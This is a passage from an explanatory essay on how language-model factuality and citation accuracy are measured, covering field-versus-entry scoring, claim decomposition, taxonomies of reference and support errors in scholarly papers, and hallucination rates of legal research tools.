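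Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of error. In a whole-entry substitution, the model describes the wrong paper, so many fields are wrong at once. When they asked GPT-5 for a 2016 paper on where cancer returns after kidney surgery, it gave a different paper on a similar subject, with the same first author and year. The title, venue, volume, issue number, pages and DOI were wrong. In an isolated slip, the model finds the right paper but gets a detail or two wrong. Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct authors, title, year and venue for *Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks*, but listed its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556.

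Of the 1,372 entries with any error, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and just 14 had three or more fields labeled "substituted". The other 463 had at least three errors of various kinds. The published totals imply that these 463 entries contain at least about half of all the wrong fields, so they explain much more of the clustering than the 14 substitutions do. Missing fields make up over 60% of all errors, so when several fields fail together, the usual reason may be that the model left them out.

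The figure of 14 may be too low, though. In the surgery example, the grader labelled the volume, issue number and pages fabricated, although they fit the journal of the substituted paper. A grader looking at a wrong number can't see whether the model invented it or copied it from another record.

The distinction affects how easily an entry can be repaired. Rao and Callison-Burch also looked up each paper in bibliographic databases and had the models revise their entries using the results. The revisions fully corrected 58% of the entries with isolated slips, but only two of the 14 substitutions.

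### What a matching rule does to the score

The author field shows how much a score can depend on the rule for a match. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main results, only the first author's surname has to match, so the faulty author list in the MuSR entry counts as correct. The rule is especially easy to satisfy here because the prompt already included the first author's name.

When the researchers required all the surnames to match, author accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. Requiring the right order as well lowered it only to 79.5%. Of the 310 entries that lost credit under the stricter rule, a third had shortened author lists, 23% had mostly different names, and 17% had extra names. The remaining 27% differed only in how surnames with accents or prefixes were written, which is not a real error.

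The stricter rule also changes which model scores best on authors. Gemini 3 Flash is slightly ahead of GPT-5 on first authors, 93.4% to 93.1%, but behind on full author lists, 80.0% to 82.3%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

Counting the correct parts makes the score less sensitive to a debatable rule like this. The stricter rule would lower overall field accuracy by only about 1.3 points, because the author list is one of about eight fields. It could lower the share of fully correct entries by as much as 11 points, to about 40%, if none of the 310 entries had another error.

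### Two rankings of the same models

GPT-5 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 on fields and loses to it on whole entries.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields correct | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Entries fully correct | 46.1% | 53.0% | 53.6% |
| Wrong fields per flawed entry | about 2.9 | about 3.4 | about 2.0 |

The last row, calculated from the published rates, explains the reversal. Claude makes slightly more errors than GPT-5, but they fall in fewer entries. Gemini makes far fewer errors than Claude, but they are spread across so many entries that Gemini has barely more error-free entries than Claude.

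Rao and Callison-Burch report that GPT-5's one-point lead on fields is statistically significant (p < 0.001) and that Claude's seven-point lead on entries narrowly misses significance (p = 0.054). Neither result fits well with their other figures. With 931 papers and the test they used, a 6.9-point gap should give a p-value of at most about 0.04. Claude also has more perfect entries in all three groups of papers. On field accuracy, Claude leads on highly cited papers and GPT-5 leads on the other two groups, and the models' confidence intervals overlap in every group. Claude's lead on whole entries is therefore probably more dependable than GPT-5's lead on fields.

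The more useful ranking depends on how the entries will be used. An author who pastes them straight into a paper wants as many perfect ones as possible, while an editor who checks every field anyway wants fewer errors to fix.

### Equal weights

Simply counting the correct parts gives a wrong page number the same weight as a wrong title. Min and colleagues state this as an assumption of FActScore, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps it. The assumption is hard to defend for references. GPT-5's entry for the wrong surgery paper could earn up to a third of the marks because the first author, year and entry type were right. An entry for the correct paper that is missing just the volume, issue number and pages would earn 67%, only twice as much.

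Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the choice of fields already sets weights. Three of Rao and Callison-Burch's nine fields (volume, issue number and pages) tell a reader where to find a paper in print, while the title is only one field. Combining those three into a single "location" field would reduce their influence, even though all the fields would still be weighted equally.

A scorer could put either GPT-5 or Claude ahead by choosing how to weight the fields, because each model is better at one group of them. On author, title, year and venue, GPT-5 averages about 86% and Claude about 83%. On volume, issue number and pages, Claude averages about 77% and GPT-5 about 72%.

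Supporters of part-counting can reply that a part count, unlike a single verdict, lets readers apply their own weights. Rao and Callison-Burch publish each model's accuracy on every field, so a librarian who doesn't care about issue numbers can leave them out. Readers can also separate omissions from false statements. The models were correct on 93% of the fields they filled in. This is a good answer for readers who see the full breakdown, but it doesn't help those who see only the 83.6%.

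### Where to cut the text

The score for a piece of prose depends on how the scorer divides it. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) divide a sentence about when and where Alfred Hitchcock died and the films he left behind. By hand, they get 15 claims, with the day, month and year of death counted separately. Their best automatic method gets eight and keeps the date whole. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would score 93% with the first division and 88% with the second.

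To measure the effect on a larger scale, they took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and divided the same texts using several methods. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT with every method except one, where it scored 35.6% and ChatGPT scored 36.8%.

That one method also accounts for most of the range. It uses a grammar parser to extract fragments of each sentence, then has a language model turn them into full sentences. Some of the results are nonsense, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and only 86% of its claims follow from the original text. The other methods all give average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. The number of claims matters less than one might expect, since the coarsest method found 20 per biography and the finest 44, and both gave an average of 33.0%.

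Closely matched models can still change rank depending on how finely the scoring method divides responses into claims. Alpaca 7B scores 2.6 points higher than Vicuna 7B with the finest method and 0.3 points lower with the coarsest. Amatya and colleagues found that even when they repeated the same method, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. A lead of two or three points on a claim-based score is therefore weak evidence that one model is more accurate than another.

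One remedy is to grade how a sentence was divided into claims. Wanner and colleagues count how many of the extracted claims the original sentence supports, and recommend discarding the rest. *DecMetrics* (2025) also checks whether the claims together cover everything in the original. These checks can expose a bad division, but there can be many ways to divide a sentence that are complete and faithful to it.

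Some researchers draw on Bertrand Russell's philosophy to find the correct way to divide an answer into claims. Russell held that the simplest facts describe a property of one thing or a relation between things. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim this way, but notes that the definition has long been contentious. Wanner and colleagues base their finest-grained method on the same idea.

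### Miller's weather

Philosophers of science wanted to say when one false theory is closer to the truth than another, a property they call truthlikeness. One approach is to count how many basic statements each theory gets right. In the 1970s, the philosopher David Miller argued that the result depends on which statements count as basic, a problem that no definition of this type solves.

Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says it is cold, rainy and windy, and Ben says it is cold, dry and still. Ann has two of three parts right and Ben has none. We can also describe the same weather in different words, calling it "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

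| | Truth | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | yes | no | no |
| Rainy | yes | yes | no |
| Windy | yes | yes | no |
| Minnesotan | yes | no | yes |
| Arizonan | yes | no | yes |

Ben has two of three parts right and Ann has none when their claims are expressed using "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". Their claims about the weather are still the same, because each set of three words can express everything the other can.

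"Minnesotan" is defined from "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with the second vocabulary could define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or cold and not Minnesotan". This was Miller's answer to the natural objection that "Minnesotan" is an artificial word. Russell's definition doesn't help, because being Minnesotan is also a property of the weather.

Some philosophers reply that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people use. A person can notice rain without knowing the temperature, but must know both to tell whether the weather is Minnesotan. It is hard, though, to say what makes a property natural without appealing to familiar vocabulary. Ilkka Niiniluoto, in his 1987 book *Truthlikeness*, accepted instead that closeness to the truth depends on what an inquirer wants to know. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, has a good reason to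 count rain as a basic part.

The same reversal can happen with real references. Gemini's wrong page range, 539–547, has the wrong first and last pages but the right length, nine pages. A model that answered 545–556 would have only the last page right. It would beat Gemini, one part to none, if the parts were the first and last pages, and lose by the same margin if they were the first page and the length.

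Miller's argument shows that any count of parts depends on how the parts are chosen. For references, Niiniluoto's reply is enough in practice, because readers use titles, DOIs and page numbers to find papers, and everyone can agree on a list of fields before testing begins. For prose, scoring software divides a text using roughly the words it contains, so scorers in effect rely on ordinary language. That rules out anything as odd as "Minnesotan", but the Hitchcock example shows that scorers still have a good deal of choice.

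### True parts, false whole

A text can also be false even when each of its claims, taken separately, is true. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football coach. The model described a single man, with the swimmer's birth year (1936) and the coach's year of death (1970). Wikipedia supports each claim for one Dick Hanley or the other, so the biography scores 100%.

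Chiang and Lee's corrected score adds two steps. A grader first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group. Every claim in a group has to agree with that page. In another example, the score for a biography of "John Hemming" that merges three people drops from 100% to 71%.

The researchers tested three models on names that several people share, giving each model passages from Wikipedia to work from. Human graders applied both scores to 100 biographies from each model.

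| Model | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beat Tulu on the original score but lost to it on the corrected one. Llama was good at copying sentences accurately from the passages but worse at telling the people apart. These are 2023 models, and Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the results don't show how often models merge different people in ordinary use.

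The order of events can mislead too. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled them and had a language model write them up as if they had happened in the new order. In one true summary, a man's violence comes before a breakup. The shuffled version puts it after the woman goes out with someone else, so she seems to have provoked it. FActScore gave the true summary the higher score 50.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. GPT-4o-mini, the model the researchers had used for FActScore, did so 64.2% of the time when it judged the whole text at once.

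This result favors the all-or-nothing view in one respect, because a verdict on the whole text can reflect connections that separate checks miss. But 64.2% is still poor, and Zheng and colleagues built the texts specifically to defeat claim-by-claim checks.

Leaving out true facts can have a similar effect. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines which facts from a news article remain after several language models discuss it. The remaining facts can mislead if the models have dropped caveats or counterevidence, even when much of the article's content remains. Precision cannot detect this, because every remaining claim is true. Recall detects it only if the missing caveat or counterevidence is on the list of facts to cover.

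Defenders of part-counting can answer that a relation between two facts is another part to check. Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the events themselves, and it does over 8% better than earlier claim-based methods. But the number of relations grows too quickly for anyone to check them all, and most don't matter. A text with $n$ claims has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of claims, so a biography with 35 claims, about the average for ChatGPT in the FActScore study, has 595 pairs.

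Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, avoid this by deciding in advance which relations matter. For each question in their benchmark, language models and human annotators write down what a good answer should contain, including any steps that must come in a certain order. Fixed rules then turn this description into yes-or-no checks, including one for whether the order is right. Scoring is still a simple count, but the method works only for questions that someone has prepared beforehand.

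The problem affects references less, because a grader can compare all the fields with the record of one paper. A reference that combines one paper's title with another's DOI then loses marks, even though both are real. Rao and Callison-Burch's rule has a small gap, however, because it counts a field as correct if it matches any version of the paper. An entry could combine the preprint's year with the journal version's venue and pages and still be "fully correct", although no version has that combination. About 45% of the quantum computing papers they first collected existed both as a preprint and as a journal article.

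## Kinds of error in scholarly references

Like an all-or-nothing score, a part count ends in a single number. People who hold the third view want a study to report separately how many references a model invented, how many have a wrong detail and how many cite a source that doesn't back the claim, because each problem has its own causes and remedy. An author who finds a wrong volume number can copy the right one from the publisher's website. An invented source has no right details to copy, so the author has to find real evidence or drop the claim. When a real source doesn't support the claim, someone has to read it and rewrite the sentence.

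The remedies differ in practice. When Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their entries using database records, the revisions fixed most entries with isolated errors but almost none that described the wrong paper. You can't predict from the total error rate alone whether such a lookup would help.

### Errors in human-written references

Long before language models could produce reference errors, medical editors and librarians sorted them into major errors, which make a source hard to find, and minor ones, which don't. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, checked 106 references from one issue of a paediatric surgery journal and found errors in 29. Mohta counted a wrong first author, journal, year, volume or first page as major, and a wrong co-author, a shortened title or a wrong last page as minor.

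Most of the errors were in the listing of co-authors, with 22 cases of wrong names and five of a wrong number of names. These errors pose a problem for GPTZero's definition of a hallucinated citation, because Shmatko and colleagues list added and dropped authors among the errors that people rarely make.

Medical researchers also separate mistakes in the reference itself from quotation errors, where the source doesn't say what the author claims. Quotation errors are the same as support errors, since the author need not have quoted any words. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

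Major errors, where the source doesn't support the claim at all, affected 8.0% of quotations, and minor errors affected 7.8%. An early study by de Lacey and colleagues includes a major error in which a paper made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the condition. In a minor error, "42 patients" should have been 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Baethge and Jergas put the rate of secondary quotations, where an author cites a review instead of the original study, at 5.3%.

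The error rate has not improved since the 1980s, and the 16.9% estimate may be too low. For 22 of the studies, Baethge and Jergas had to estimate how many times authors had cited each reference. The combined error rate was 12.7% in those studies and 21.5% in the other 24. Anyone who looks for support errors in AI-written papers needs to compare them with human-written papers, where about one citation in twelve has a serious support error.

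### Ansari's five categories

GPTZero published 100 references from 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers, and Ansari sorted them into five categories. Each reference got a main code for its most obvious fault and a second code for another fault.

| Category | What is wrong | Example | Main code | Either code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing matches a real work | A paper on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" | 66 | 67 |
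| Partial attribute corruption | Real and false details are mixed | Nine engineers who did publish together in 2020, with the wrong title and journal | 27 | 30 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier leads to a different paper | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with another paper's preprint number | 4 | 33 |
| Placeholder hallucination | The model left blanks unfilled | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" | 2 | 6 |
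| Semantic hallucination | The title is plausible but no such paper exists | "Progress in mechanistic interpretability", credited to "Nanda, N." | 1 | 64 |

Going by the main codes, two thirds of the references are total fabrications, and Ansari concludes that language models invent sources by default instead of corrupting real ones. But in the last column, which adds the two sets of codes together, identifier hijacking rises from 4 references to 33, and semantic hallucination from 1 to 64.

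Identifier hijacking deserves more attention than its 4% share would normally get, because a working link looks like proof that a source exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental disorders, and 35 of its 176 references were invented. Of the invented references, 33 had a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated papers.

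Ansari's procedure gave each of the 100 references two error codes, so the result that every reference combined two kinds of error, which Ansari presents as a critical finding, was the only one possible. The most common pair, given to 50 references, was total fabrication and semantic hallucination, which together describe an invented paper with a plausible title. Language models seldom give invented papers implausible titles, so the second code adds little to the first.

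The categories also overlap. A total fabrication is defined as sharing nothing with any real work, not even the venue, but the avatar paper names a real journal. Partial attribute corruption includes crediting real authors with papers they didn't write, which would also cover the "Nanda, N." reference if that is the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, as GPTZero suspects. Ansari coded all 100 references alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would have categorized them the same way.

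Even a perfect coder would sometimes lack the information needed to classify an error. Ansari describes a reference to "Mineclip", by Mehdi Azabou and others, as invented details attached to a real preprint number. The authors who cited it later explained that they meant *Mine Your Own View*, a real paper whose first author is Mehdi Azabou, and Shmatko and colleagues added the correction to their page. The reference was badly garbled, not invented, but a coder could not have known that without asking the authors.

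Causes are even harder to infer. Ansari also found one of the false references, to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", in an earlier preprint, and suggests that a language model learned the error from that preprint during training. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint looks like an early version of the same work. The authors may have reused their old bibliography.

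The sample is the main reason not to rely on the 66%. GPTZero's software flags references that it can't find online, and the company's definition of a hallucination leaves out errors that a person might plausibly have made, such as misspellings and missing page numbers. Ansari's sample therefore excludes most ordinary detail errors. A single paper also supplied 13 of the 100 references. The 66% is the share of suspected inventions that were entirely invented, so it is weak evidence of how language models usually go wrong.

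### Invention or distortion

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which used a different sample, came to the opposite conclusion, that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent new ones. It sorts references that failed verification by how closely they resemble a real publication. Only 6.0% had no detectable resemblance to one, 4.7% were loosely inspired by real work, 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, and 58.3% were "probable real", meaning they narrowly missed the threshold for a match.

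That conclusion is also shaky. The matching software, rather than the models, may be at fault for many of the "probable real" references. Without them, the share with no resemblance to real work rises from 6% to 14%. Measuring text similarity also tends to hide invented references, because a made-up title built from a field's stock phrases will resemble some real title. In İlter's second audit, most of the fabricated references had titles close enough to real ones to count as partial matches.

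In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) manually checked suspicious references in computing education papers from 2021 to early 2026 and found a more even split. Fourteen papers contained 30 references with verifiably false details. Thirteen of these references were wholly invented, and the other 17 combined a real title with false authors. One of the 17 gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a well-known paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who didn't write it.

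Their search was better at finding these hybrids than inventions. It covered any reference whose title matched a record held by ACM, a large computing publisher, but whose authors didn't. It covered references with no match only if they appeared to name a computing education venue, so it didn't count invented papers attributed to other venues.

The same study shows why kinds of error are worth reporting. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose author lists disagreed with ACM's records. In 229 of them, the reference was correct in the published PDF, but ACM's database held a garbled copy. Another 225 had real errors in the author list, usually missing names, and most of the rest were acceptable variations. Reporting only a single mismatch rate would have attributed hundreds of errors to authors who hadn't made them. To fix the garbled copies, the publisher needs to repair its data.

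The mix of invented and distorted references matters to a conference choosing checking software. If most errors are inventions, a title search may be enough, but catching hybrids also requires comparing authors and identifiers. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for such software, has a taxonomy that sorts errors by type and severity. But it also counts a reference as hallucinated whenever no real source matches all its essential fields, which groups hybrids with inventions.

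### What a middle grade hides

Some researchers compromise with three grades. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, call a reference valid if all its major fields are correct, hallucinated if they find no credible match, and partially valid if it overlaps with a real work but has at least one error. They tested about 200 references from three models and report each model's share of hallucinated references, from about 12% to 21%. They don't report how many were partially valid, so a reader can't tell how many of the non-hallucinated references were fully correct.

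Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, turned the grades into points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recommended 100 papers on 20 computing topics, and each reference earned 2 points if it was correct, 1 if it was partly correct and 0 if the paper didn't exist. For *Mega*, the model gave the right title, year and first author but the wrong co-authors and conference. That reference earned 1 point, the same score it would have received if its only error had been a wrong page number.

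Averaging the points hides even more. Niimi's published figures imply about 17 correct references, 64 partly correct ones and 19 invented ones, which gives an average of 0.98. A model that got 49 references fully correct and invented the other 51 would have the same average, but its user would have to identify and delete the invented references instead of mostly correcting details.

Niimi found some evidence about causes by measuring how closely the model's references matched the real records, instead of using the grades. Among the 81 references to papers that exist, the match was closer for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75) and almost word for word above roughly 1,000 citations. This fits the idea that models garble the details of papers that rarely appear in their training data.

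Linardon and colleagues also used three grades, but they published a field-by-field breakdown of the errors in the middle grade. Of the 141 references to real works, 77 were accurate and 64 had errors. The table compares two of the six reviews with the total.

| Wrong field | Depression overview (8 flawed references) | Body dysmorphic disorder overview (18 flawed references) | All six reviews (64 flawed references) |
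|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| Journal | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Authors | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| Year | 5 | 5 | 33 |
| Volume | 4 | 12 | 39 |
| Issue | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| Pages | 5 | 11 | 39 |
| DOI | 6 | 14 | 51 |

The 64 references in the middle grade had 261 wrong fields, or about four each. These errors also varied widely in seriousness. Every flawed reference in the depression overview had the right title and journal, so a reader could find the paper quickly. In the overview of body dysmorphic disorder, a less studied condition, half the flawed references had the wrong title.

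Studies also define the middle grade differently. Ansari treats the nine engineers' reference, which has real authors and a wrong title, as partly real. Niimi would probably have scored it 0, having relied mainly on the title to confirm that a paper existed.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Support errors need a separate set of categories, because a reference can be correct even when the cited paper doesn't support the claim. For *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) collected 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited papers. Five life sciences students compared each citing passage with the full text of the cited paper and found errors in 39.2% of the citations.

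In 7.9% of all citations, the source was relevant but didn't establish everything the author claimed, and in 7.1% it contained nothing relevant. Authors oversimplified the source in 3.6%, contradicted it in 3.0%, used it second-hand in 2.7% and misquoted a number in 1.2%. In the largest group, 13.6%, it was unclear what the source was meant to support, often because the author had cited several papers at once.

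Sarol and colleagues added that last category. Without it, the error rate is 25.6%, still above the 16.9% in Baethge and Jergas's meta-analysis. The labels are also uncertain, since the students' agreement reached a kappa of only 0.31 in the practice rounds, although later reviews corrected some of the labels.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides support errors more finely, into nine kinds, and tests whether eight language models can tell them apart. The table shows the range of the models' F1 scores when they reasoned before answering. F1 combines the share of a category's cases that a model finds with the share of its labels for that category that are right, with 1 as a perfect score.

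| Label | Example | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
| No evidence | Moth research cited for a claim about electronic devices | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Entity error | The source used DeepSeek, the author writes ChatGPT | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Opposite | The source found an effect, the author reports none | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Numeric error | 30% becomes 50% | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
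| Over-generalisation | A finding about Twitter becomes one about all social media | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | A general finding becomes a narrow one | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Tortured phrase | "Machine learning" becomes "device learning" | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Partial evidence | A study of heart disease and stroke cited for cancer as well | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

The counts don't show how common each kind of error is in published papers. Liu and colleagues took some of their examples from an earlier dataset of correct and distorted citations, and made the rest by writing accurate citing sentences and then distorting them. They found at least one published example of every kind except "other".

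The models were much better at detecting errors than at classifying them. With reasoning, their average F1 across the ten labels was 54%, but it rose to 95% when Liu and colleagues merged the nine kinds of error into one "incorrect" label. Reasoning added 13 points to the ten-label score and only 1.4 to the two-label score. For now, an automatic checker can give an author a useful warning, but it is much less reliable at identifying what went wrong.

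The 95% probably overstates how well such a checker would work on real papers. "No evidence", the easiest kind to recognise, makes up nearly half of the incorrect citations. Liu and colleagues also gave the models the relevant passage from each source, whereas a real checker would have to find it. Sarol and colleagues' search software missed almost half of the relevant sentences. When they supplied the right sentences, their best model's F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.75, with only three labels. Those tools were from 2024, and current models may search better.

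Some of the models' mistakes are disagreements about how strict to be. In one source, the newer of two datasets has 278 more annotations than the older, but the citing sentence gives the difference as 300. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the 278 and then accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation", which counted as a mistake. Qwen-3.6-Plus noticed the tortured phrase "device learning" and dismissed it as a typo. Many editors would agree with the models in both cases. A tortured phrase may be a sign that someone used paraphrasing software to disguise copied text, but a sentence that contains one can still report its source accurately.

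Support errors don't always come from careless reading. According to Liu and colleagues, a fault in the system that links DOIs to papers led thousands of unrelated studies to cite the moth paper. The researchers had presumably never seen that paper, so reading their sources more closely wouldn't help, and the links themselves have to be fixed.

Checks on metadata can't detect most support errors. In one of Liu and colleagues' published examples, researchers wrote that they had held three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". One of the studies they cited had only counted how many groups other researchers used (the median was five) and recommended no number. The team that ran that study later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that about half had mistaken its description for advice. A citation like this can have the right title, authors, year and DOI,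 in which case it would pass Zhao and colleagues' title search, get full marks for field accuracy and fit none of Ansari's five categories.

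## Kinds of error in legal answers and court filings

Lawyers in the United States cite earlier court decisions to show a judge what the law is. Judges often have to follow those decisions, so a false citation can misstate the law as well as send a reader to the wrong page. A typical citation looks like this:

*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

The case name identifies the parties. The reporter citation, 997 F.2d 762, means the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, a published collection of decisions. The next number is the pinpoint page, or pincite, where the relevant passage should be. The brackets give the court and the year. The surrounding text adds the proposition, which is the legal point the lawyer wants the case to support. It sometimes includes a quotation too.

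Each of these parts can be wrong while the others are right. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the false citations in real court filings into five kinds. (A different team, led by another Liu, produced the nine kinds of support error in scholarly papers.)

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
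| Case name mismatch | The name and the reporter citation belong to different cases | "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.", with a database number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Incorrect pincite | The case is right but the page is wrong | Page 511 instead of page 514 |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words are not in the decision | A line about courts' power "to police themselves", attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* |
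| Content misrepresentation | A real case doesn't support the proposition | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a point about defamatory statements that the decision doesn't make |

Misquotes and support errors are easy to confuse. A misquote can leave the meaning intact, as when someone writes "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs". A support error can remain after the misquotes are fixed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer learned that some quotations in a brief did not exist and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

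The five kinds of error don't separate inventions from slips. Liu and colleagues found 17 small human mistakes in appellate briefs from before 2022, including "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". Under their definitions, a wrong volume number makes a citation either non-existent or a mismatch, even if a reader could find the case by its name. A scheme based on whether the intended case was identifiable would class it as a detail error.

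The five kinds also don't cover a real case that a lawyer quotes and describes accurately but that a later court has overturned. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists this error separately as "bad law". Reading the cited case won't reveal that it was overturned, so lawyers use a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each case.

### Two questions about each answer

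A legal research tool can give a wrong answer that cites a real case, or a correct answer that cites an irrelevant one. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, therefore checked whether each answer was correct and, if it was, whether the cited authority supported it. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Labels | Outcome |
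|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct, misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

Under these rules, one false statement makes an answer incorrect, but an answer that covers only part of the question can still be correct. A missing citation is treated as less serious than a bad one, because an answer without a citation makes no false claim about a source.

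The second row is the debatable one, because the user gets the right answer. Magesh and colleagues count it as hallucinated because the tool falsely states that *Miranda* supports the answer. They also think this type of error may be more dangerous than an invented case. A quick search exposes an invented case, but someone has to read a real one and compare it with the claim. A drawback of their definition is that one rate combines wrong answers with right answers that have bad citations.

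The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions the tools failed. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 30 asked for simple facts (such as who wrote an opinion), and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to three commercial tools. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them.

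| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Two tools look equally reliable in the second-to-last column but differ in the last, which is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI searched only a collection of in-house guides, so it often couldn't give a useful answer. When it did give a complete answer, it was wrong or misgrounded about as often as Westlaw's tool.

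Westlaw's high rate may partly reflect its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without search. An earlier study, *Large Legal Fictions* by Matthew Dahl and three co-authors, found average hallucination rates of 58% to 82% for general-purpose models on legal questions.

Graders can apply these labels fairly consistently. A fourth grader, working only from the written instructions, relabelled 48 answers and gave the same outcome as the original graders for 85.4% of them (a kappa of 0.77). Both figures measure agreement on the three outcomes in the table, but not on why an answer failed.

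Many of the published errors involve real cases that the tools described incorrectly. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. It attributed to a court a policy that the defendant, the company behind the online game *Second Life*, had announced. It also reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI described the decision in *Arturo D.* as good law while citing *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it.

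Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case flagged as bad law. If so, the false statement stays in the answer without the citation that would have been the reader's best clue to the error.

These results describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests. The journal version of the article appeared in 2025, so the age of the results is easy to miss. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, for example, cites that version for the statement that such systems do hallucinate, at rates of 17% to 33%. Hicks reports on a test of briefs written by newer models, run by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had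 set aside, gave up points that the client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The last two faults involve no false citation, so Magesh and colleagues' two questions would not necessarily reveal them.

### What vendors meant by "hallucination-free"

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues argue that this can be true only in the sense that each link leads to a real document. By that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*. That case is real, but Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote the opinion, and hardly anyone has cited it.

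The narrow standard has some value. A company can enforce it with software, since checking a link against a database requires no legal judgement, and a working link gives the lawyer something to read. But the standard rules out only fabrication, and a buyer could easily think the slogan covers support errors too.

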